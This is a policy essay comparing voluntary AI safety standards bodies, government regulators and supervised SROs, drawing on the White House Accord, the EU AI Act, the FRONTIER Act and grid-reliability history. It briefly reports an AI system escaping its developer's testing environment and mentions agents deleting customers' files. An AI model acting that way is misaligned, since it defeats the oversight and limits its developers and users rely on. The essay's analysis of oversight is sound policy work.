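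The study relied on factories' own reports of their releases, and companies that join a programme may differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture. But the later *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) did more to account for these differences and also found that the programme hadn't helped. Members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it.

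The same two researchers found, however, that accidents were much rarer at members' plants. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If that is right, voluntary AI standards should work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as stolen weights or an agent that deletes customers' files, and worst against misuse that harms strangers, which is the focus of most stress tests.

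The chemical association later required independent certification of members' management systems. An AI body could require this from the start and avoid a decade in which bad performers use its name.

#### Customers, governments and insurers

Publicity is the easiest form of pressure, because a standards body can publish a list of who passed without anyone's permission. It works if buyers care about the results. Underwriters Laboratories, a company that tests consumer products, can charge manufacturers for certification because buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. But few people who use a chatbot to plan a holiday will check its biosecurity results. Hospitals and banks have more reason to check, since a failure could expose them to lawsuits.

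Large customers can write the standard into their contracts. Shops that accept payment cards already agree, in their contracts with their banks, to follow a private security standard that the big card companies wrote. If thieves steal card data from a shop that didn't comply, the card company can fine the bank, which passes the cost on to the shop. Most shops obey because they can't do without card payments.

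The nearest equivalent in AI is cloud computing. Many developers rent computing power from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, or reach business customers through their platforms. If all three refused to carry models that hadn't passed an audit, few developers could ignore the standard. However, these companies also sell their own models, so an agreement among them to shut out competitors would likely draw an antitrust suit. Each would be safer adopting its own rule and accepting any qualified auditor.

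Governments can exert similar pressure as buyers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. This would matter most to companies that want government work. It would put no pressure on a developer like Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing its models.

Insurers could charge less for audited models, as the nuclear insurer does for well-rated plants. Some insurers are now moving to exclude AI harm altogether because they lack the data to price it, and audits could supply some of that data. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is best suited to ordinary operational losses, and less suited to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer can use thousands of past cases to estimate how often an agent sends a payment to the wrong account,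 but there is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics. A policy also has a maximum payout, so the insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it.

### How well AI companies have kept their promises

The Biden White House obtained the first large set of voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. Sixteen companies eventually signed up to eight of them, including outside security testing, protecting model weights and reporting on their models' limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

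A company that scores zero may still guard its weights well and say nothing about how, which could be sensible. But if it publishes no evidence, the public can't tell whether it kept its promises. The scores are better evidence of how well outsiders can check these companies than of how safe the companies are.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, studied written policies instead. They took the twelve safety frameworks that METR had also reviewed and scored each against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention a practice, to 100%. Each of the four groups of criteria below counts for a quarter of the total score.

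| Group | What it covers | Best company | Median | Best of every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Which dangers the company looks for | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | How much risk it accepts and how it measures it | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | Which safeguards it will use | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Who decides, and who checks them | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
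| Overall | | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 51% |

The last column shows that a company copying the best-scoring commitment on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 51%, nearly three times the median. When a company objects that a commitment is impractical, people drafting a standard may be able to point to a competitor that has already made it. The gap between the combined score and the median is largest in governance. G42, for example, commits to annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework, while Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only whether it followed procedures, and most of the others promise less. Risk analysis has the lowest combined score, which suggests that companies lack good methods as well as willingness.

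The low scores are less damning than they look. Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured a young industry against practices that other industries took decades to develop. Like METR's tally, the scores also cover only written commitments, so a company would score badly if its excellent practices were unwritten, and could score well while breaking every written promise. A company could also earn points for setting a capability threshold that its models would reach only long after becoming dangerous.

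The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's framework has firmer commitments. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a broader range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. They also publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. A standards body could use a review like this to find missing clauses, but it would still need auditors to check whether companies follow the existing ones.

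#### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with the models' abilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 in February 2026, so the score doesn't reflect the change.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the world could be less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its practical reasons were that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that some of the strongest safeguards, especially security against the best-equipped states, were probably out of reach for a company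 working alone.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do. It adds regular public Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious.

The argument about competitors is good, and it is also the best argument for a shared standard, which would make rivals pause too. But any member of a voluntary body could use the same argument to leave, as long as one serious competitor stayed outside. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made its original pledge, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change. Customers and employees who had relied on the pledge had no way to enforce it.

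Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 even though it had dropped the pledge and no rule required the delay. But a competitor deciding whether to match that delay couldn't have counted on it in advance.

A standards body could deal with the problem by making the pledge conditional. Companies would commit to pausing after a failed test, but the commitment would take effect only once developers with, say, 80% of the computing power used for frontier training had signed. Until then, signatories would have no obligation to pause. Afterwards, a member would have to give a year's notice before leaving, so it couldn't avoid a pause by resigning on the day it failed a test. A reckless developer could still be among those that hadn't signed, and the companies would probably argue for months about how to measure the 80%.

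### The White House Accord and the Paris call

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
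- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The Accord covers more of the leading American developers than SAFA's founding group does. Meta and Nvidia both signed, although their chief executives had opposed the planned federal standards body. Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Companies probably found the Accord easier to sign because it requires less of them. Each company remains responsible for its own safety, as Zuckerberg had wanted.

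An outsider can check whether a company has appointed an auditor and set up a board committee, but it is much harder to check whether its controls are "robust", because the Accord doesn't define the word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. One company could hire a team for three weeks and another for a year, and both could say they had kept the promise. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

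The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and it has no penalty for a company that breaks it. A company that broke its promises could still face legal consequences, because US consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and investors can sue over false statements. But a plaintiff has to show that a statement was false, and it is hard to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust".

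The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, as did four civil-society organisations and ten companies. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Several of these companies don't build frontier models. Neither the US nor the Chinese government signed.

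BetaKit reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. If the directory appears, it will be easy to see which companies have contributed to it. But the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

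| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six, all American | Ten, from several countries |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, Netherlands |
| Easiest promise to check | Each company has an outside auditor and a board committee | Test results appear in a public directory |
| Hardest promise to check | Controls are "robust" | Companies can shut a system down in time |
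| Penalty for a breach | None | None announced |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. They could make the two promises much easier to check by agreeing on a few details with SAFA or directly with their customers. Each would name its auditor, publish the assurance level and main conclusions every year, and announce within a week if the auditor resigned or the company refused it access. A customer could then cancel its contract if the report didn't arrive on time, without proving that anything was wrong with the model.

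## Choosing between industry standards and government regulation

A voluntary standards body can't make a company join, and it may not be able to stop one from leaving. A government can require companies to join and stay, but only if legislators pass a law that covers the right companies and sets the right requirements. Several laws already cover frontier developers. Most of them require each company to publish and follow its own safety policy, but don't set a test that every company has to pass.

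### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations, including adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure their models against attack. The Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

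The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't specify how hard testers should try or what result is good enough. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and others, fills in some of the detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, report to the Commission on each model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

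California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow their frameworks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the other two. By July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed SB 315 alongside the other two as a closely related law.

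| Law or scheme | Common standard | Test | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A voluntary code offers one way to comply | Required for models with systemic risk | Not in the Act; the Code expects outside evaluators in most cases | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | None | Whatever the developer's framework promises | No | $1 million per violation |
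| New York RAISE Act | None | Whatever the developer's framework promises | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US order of June 2026 | Secret benchmark for hacking ability | Voluntary | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill, as introduced) | Minimum requirements for frameworks | Licensed verifiers assess the largest developers | Every year for large developers | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

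For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty is $600 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than half an hour of that company's revenue.

Two other California bills dealt with AI auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but wouldn't have required developers to hire one. SB 813 would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given the developers of certified models some protection in court. Neither bill became law that year.

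CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the same few measures recur in US and foreign rules, including writing a safety framework, publishing it and assessing risks. This makes a standards body's job easier, because one well-written framework could satisfy several governments. But the rules agree on which documents a company should produce, not on the thresholds in them, so two companies could both comply while keeping thresholds as different as the ones they use now.

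### Voluntary federal testing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a federal test of models' hacking ability. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to write a classified benchmark and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical order less than two weeks earlier, and the only substantive difference was that it allowed 90 days.

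The scheme is voluntary. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, according to a section quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by its August deadline. The framework covers only cyberattacks, although CAISI's separate agreements with developers also cover biological and chemical weapons.

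One advantage of a secret benchmark is that developers can't train their models to pass it. But outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible, and officials can change it without telling anyone. Davis Wright Tremaine also asks whether the government might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. That worry seems reasonable, because a company that had seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic to disable Fable 5 might not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

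The order could identify a dangerous model but doesn't specify what should happen to it. To count as a stress test in the sense used here, it would need to set a consequence that the developer knew about beforehand.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would place heavier duties on larger developers, with size measured by revenue and spending over the previous three years.

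| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outsider audit compliance every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Keep a licensed verifier, which judges whether the safeguards are good enough |

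An auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, however weak, but a verifier can find the company dangerous even if it follows that framework perfectly.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. To get a licence, a verifier must submit its proposed tests and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses the licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

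The definition of "acceptable" safeguards is a weak point, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $20 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Most people who live near the damage would want a stricter rule. The estimate of benefits would also come mainly from the company.

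The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. That protects small companies from steadily expanding regulation. But if better training methods produced a dangerous model with less computing power, the department would need a new law to cover it.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. A final order would require a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order. No federal official could use any other power to restrict a model on those grounds, which would make it harder to repeat what happened to Fable 5.

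#### Where the bill stands

The bill hasn't passed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. It had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress starts in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

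Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Her party will control both houses of Congress, but Trump could still veto the bill.

Much of the disagreement is about whether federal law should block state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan changed this in November so that stricter state laws would survive. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for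 three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought blocking state laws made it harmful overall.

Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, argues that different rules in each state are especially costly for small businesses. His group estimates that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but roughly $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's assumptions about AI adoption.

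Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that a three-year block could leave states unable to act when AI develops in unexpected ways. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Fiefia's own bill, which required safety plans and incident reports, died in Utah's Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

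### How industry bodies and regulators compare

| | Voluntary industry body | Government regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can change a rule as soon as members agree | Usually has to publish a draft and take comments |
| Expertise | Can borrow engineers from members | Struggles to match industry pay |
| Unwilling developers | Can't reach them | Can reach them if the law's threshold covers them |
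| Foreign developers | Can invite them | Can set conditions for selling in its market |
| Secret information | Gets company secrets, with members' consent | Has intelligence on attackers, and can demand company records |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, publicity, penalties in contracts | Fines, suspension, prosecution |
| Independence | At risk from members | At risk from politicians and lobbying |
| Public legitimacy | Nobody outside the industry chose it | Answers to elected officials and courts |

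The first row is less clear-cut in practice, because government can move quickly when it doesn't have to compel anyone, and companies that have to agree with each other can be slow. The federal government finished its hacking tests two months after Trump ordered them. OpenAI said in mid-September that it was working on a standards body with its rivals, as The Straits Times reported, but SAFA was still a plan in December.

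Binding rules do take longer than voluntary commitments. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its regulations, and developers at least a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If AI ability keeps doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold in that year. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). That promise is much less demanding than the Act's requirements, and nobody can fine a company for missing the deadline.

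Foreign developers are hard to regulate under any approach. Thomas would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a closed foreign model unless the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) had certified the version sold in the US. A determined person could still use the model through a foreign website, but Thomas thinks the rule would cover most use because businesses account for more of it than individuals do.

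Legitimacy may matter more than it did a year ago. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That result doesn't show which safety rules people want, and many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. But it would be hard to explain to voters why a board that the companies set up should decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable.

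#### Is self-policing enough?

According to Stan, Bill Gates and former Meta executive Nick Clegg criticised self-regulation in September. Their case is that much of the harm from a model can fall on people other than its developer. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, for example, patients suffer most of the harm, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it. A voluntary standard can reduce this underspending but leaves the decision with the company.

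The history of other industries mostly supports critics of industry self-regulation. Responsible Care didn't speed up chemical companies' pollution cuts, and peer pressure didn't fix the Peach Bottom nuclear plant until a regulator shut it down.

Secrecy adds to the problem. When sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin pointed out that an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and she argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Companies voluntarily disclosed many of the year's incidents, but the public cannot tell how many they kept quiet about. A duty to report gives an employee who knows about an incident a specific rule to cite.

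Some of the companies accept part of this argument. Sam Altman asked for national and international standards when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September. The labs' first choice was also a standards body under federal supervision.

#### Can regulators keep up?

Thomas doubts that an ordinary agency could do the job. It would need engineers who earn about $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. It would also have to give notice and take comments before changing most rules. In theory Congress could exempt an AI agency from these pay and rulemaking constraints, but he argues that it has never done so for an agency, and that it creates self-regulatory organizations (SROs) when it wants high pay and faster rule changes.

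He is probably right about the salaries, but some regulators partly close the gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and it pays its staff more than the normal federal scale. Britain's AISI also shows that a government can hire good testers if it spends enough money. However, AISI doesn't have to issue binding rules or defend them in court, which takes up much of a regulator's time.

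The immature science of testing is a bigger obstacle to government regulation than salaries are. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. If a law required a particular test today and the test turned out to be bad, companies might have to keep running it for years, whereas an industry body could drop it in a month.

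But an industry body doesn't have good test methods either, so it would also be guessing, with less pressure to replace a guess that suits its members. The lack of good methods is a reason to keep the details of tests out of the statute, but a weak reason to let companies decide whether to be tested at all. People who favour regulation for its power to compel and people who favour industry for its knowledge can agree on both points.

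### Ways to combine them

In the most systematic comparison, Mitch and colleagues at RAND describe four ways to get developers to protect their models. These range from full regulation to cooperation without common rules.

| Model | How it works | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new federal institute inspects high-risk developers and can suspend their operations | High | High | High |
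| Authorisation for federal use | Only developers that meet the standard can sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium certifies members and publishes a register | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies share intelligence, test defences and help vet staff | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the judgement of researchers who studied existing schemes and interviewed experts, since nobody has tried any of the four on frontier AI. They also cover only security, so they don't show which of the four would produce the most reliable bookkeeping agent. Mitch and colleagues think companies may follow rules they helped write more meaningfully than imposed rules, an advantage of the industry-led version that the ratings don't fully reflect.

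They don't recommend a single approach. They think people who expect frontier AI to cause catastrophes have good reason to want government enforcement, while those who expect less harm could reasonably choose a lighter approach. A government could also combine approaches by sharing intelligence now, buying only from companies that an industry body has certified, and adding enforcement when Congress acts.

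#### An SRO under a government agency

A supervised SRO is meant to combine the industry's knowledge with the force of law. In Thomas's design, the supervising agency would approve or send back every rule, veto board members, approve the budget and hear appeals. It could also punish the SRO for neglecting its duties and enforce the rules against a company directly if the SRO didn't.

Existing supervisors have different powers over SROs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can rewrite the rules of the SROs it oversees. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order the electricity grid's SRO to propose a standard on a particular problem. But Thomas points out that FERC can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. He would combine the two agencies' powers, letting the agency request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate.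 He would also limit the changes an agency could make, because an agency under a hostile president might otherwise take over the drafting.

The US Constitution requires some of this supervision. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private group the power to bind others unless the government keeps control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers fix hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a scheme in which industry boards proposed coal prices and a public commission decided them.

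It can be hard to tell how much regulatory power Congress may give a private body. In 2020 Congress set up a private authority for horse racing whose rules the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject but not change. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this arrangement gave the authority too much power, and Congress amended the law within weeks. Appeals courts then disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider.

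Enforcement carries a similar risk. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA, the brokerage industry's SRO, from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that tried to pull a product from the market overnight might face the same objection. The statute governing that body should therefore let the agency overseeing it edit its rules, and should require the agency to confirm severe penalties quickly. A purely voluntary SAFA wouldn't have this problem, because its members would be bound only by contracts they had signed.

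#### Laws that point to industry standards

A law can also set the goal and let a separate standard supply the details, as the EU's AI Act does. A developer can use the Code of Practice to show that it complies. Once Europe's standards organisations publish formal standards, regulators will presume that a company following them meets the duties those standards cover. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act take a weaker approach, requiring developers to explain how they have incorporated recognised standards and industry best practice, but neither specifies which ones.

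A law that refers to SAFA's standards could give its work legal weight without a new agency. But if the law refers to whatever version of a standard is current, the companies can weaken the law by revising the standard. US federal regulations usually avoid this by referring to a dated edition, so an agency has to act before a new edition takes legal effect. With frontier AI, the dated edition could be obsolete in six months. The law could require an agency to accept or reject each new edition within, say, 30 days, with the old one staying in force until the agency decides.

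The arrangement also fails if nobody writes the standard on time. Europe's standards organisations missed their 2025 deadline for the standards that support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which left companies with legal duties and little guidance on how to meet them.

#### Protection from lawsuits

SB 813 would have attracted developers to certification by making them harder to sue. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit over harm its model caused, full protection would be worth an average of $50 million a year, about nine times the maximum cost of running the 11-campaign ransomware test twice.

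Full legal protection would also remove one reason for developers to prevent harms the test doesn't cover. A developer that learned of a new jailbreak the day after certification could do nothing and still win in court, and the victims would pay for the damage. It would be safer to treat a pass as evidence of reasonable care that a victim could rebut by showing that the developer hid something from the testers or ignored a known weakness. This weaker protection is worth less to developers, so fewer would join just to get it.

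Fathom, an advocacy group, supports a competitive market of independent verifiers and welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a step towards one. Competition should lower prices and encourage better tests. It could also lead developers to choose the most lenient verifier, particularly if every certificate gave the same legal protection. The possibility of revoking verifiers' licences under the Act partly addresses this problem, but it works only after a verifier's mistake has come to light.

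### How the grid's voluntary rules became law

The American electricity industry moved from voluntary standards to mandatory ones. After a blackout in the north-eastern United States in 1965, power companies founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote rules for running the grid, such as requirements to keep enough spare capacity and train operators. For almost 40 years, a company that broke these rules faced little more than pressure from its peers.

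On 14 August 2003, several of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The outages spread through the grid within hours and cut off power to about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and the organisation overseeing that part of the grid had violated several of NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

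NERC had been asking Congress for that since the 1990s, but the proposal had stalled along with larger energy bills. Congress passed it in 2005. The law let FERC choose an SRO, and FERC chose NERC in 2006. NERC submitted 107 standards, many of them based on the old voluntary rules. FERC approved 83 in March 2007 and held back the other 24 until NERC supplied missing details. The approved standards became enforceable that June, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

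Grid companies share the same wires, so one company's untrimmed trees can black out another's customers. That gave them more reason to cooperate than AI developers have. Voluntary rules still weren't enough, because trimming trees costs money every year and large blackouts are rare.

Industry's early drafting helped, though, because Congress didn't have to write technical rules and FERC could approve most of the standards less than two years after the law passed. If SAFA writes clauses that an auditor can check, a future supervisor could adopt them in the same way. It would probably hold back vague clauses, as FERC did with 24 of the industry's standards.

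Enforceable rules came 46 months after the blackout. If AI ability kept doubling every four months, it would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time, so waiting for a disaster and then legislating at the same speed would be far too slow.

Mandatory rules also didn't protect the grid from every hazard. After a freeze in Texas knocked out power plants in 2011, federal investigators and NERC recommended better protection against cold. No mandatory national standard followed until after another freeze in February 2021, when millions of people lost power and more than 200 died. NERC, the supervised SRO, had the power to act throughout those ten years but didn't use it. Thomas's deadlines are meant to prevent this kind of delay.

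### The same failed test under three systems

Suppose a developer's model is already on sale when it takes the ransomware test, and seven of the 11 gangs lock the simulated hospital's records. The developer can't blame bad luck, because if each gang's true chance of success were 25%, the limit for passing, seven or more would succeed less than 1% of the time. It claims instead that a real hospital would have better defences than the simulated one.

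The rules require the developer to limit the model's hacking-related features to vetted customers within three days. The developer would lose $40 million a month in sales until a repaired version passes. All the figures are invented.

**A voluntary body** can announce the result and expel the developer if it refuses. Suppose expulsion would cost the company $100 million in lost contracts. It would do better financially to obey if it expects the repair to take less than two and a half months, and to leave if it expects longer. The worst flaws usually take longest to repair, so the company would have the most reason to leave when the flaw is most serious. A contract with a year's notice period would help, but the body would have to go to court to enforce it while the model stayed on sale.

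**A supervised SRO** doesn't have to worry about the company resigning. Its staff can order extra monitoring at once. In Thomas's design, the supervising agency is responsible for suspending a released model, so somebody there has to confirm the restriction before the three days are up. The developer can appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency and a federal court. If the restriction doesn't apply during the appeal, criminals could have months to use the weakness. The statute should keep the restriction in force while the SRO's technical staff check the complaint about the simulation, perhaps by repeating a few campaigns on a better-defended network.

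**A direct regulator** has the strongest powers but may not be able to use them here. In California, the developer has broken the law only if it failed to follow its own framework, and the fine for one violation would be $1 million. The European Commission could demand restrictions if it found a serious systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order only for a risk that one incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An attack on one hospital group might fall below those thresholds.

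The size of the fine also matters. A developer fined $1 million a day for a single violation would pay about $30 million a month, which is $10 million a month less than it would lose by taking the features off sale. Defying an emergency order would cost it $10 million a day, or about $300 million a month.

| | Voluntary body | Supervised SRO | Direct regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the developer cooperates | Restricted within 3 days | Restricted within 3 days | Restricted within 3 days |
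| If it refuses | It leaves and keeps selling | The agency confirms the order | The regulator needs a legal ground that fits |
| If it disputes the simulation | The body can retest quickly, but members may press for a lenient result | Technical staff retest while the order stands | A court may have to weigh technical evidence |
| Most likely failure | The developer resigns | Appeals delay the order | The law doesn't treat a failed test as a violation |

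The three systems would work about equally well for a developer that wants to fix its model, and the voluntary one could start first. If the developer doesn't want to fix it, the supervised SRO looks best, provided its statute makes a failed test sufficient grounds for a temporary restriction. A direct regulator with the same clause could do nearly as well if it had enough skilled testers. Without the clause, either body would have to prove that a catastrophe was close before restricting the model. The 11 campaigns can't prove that, because they measure how often a gang with these resources would succeed, not whether one is planning an attack.
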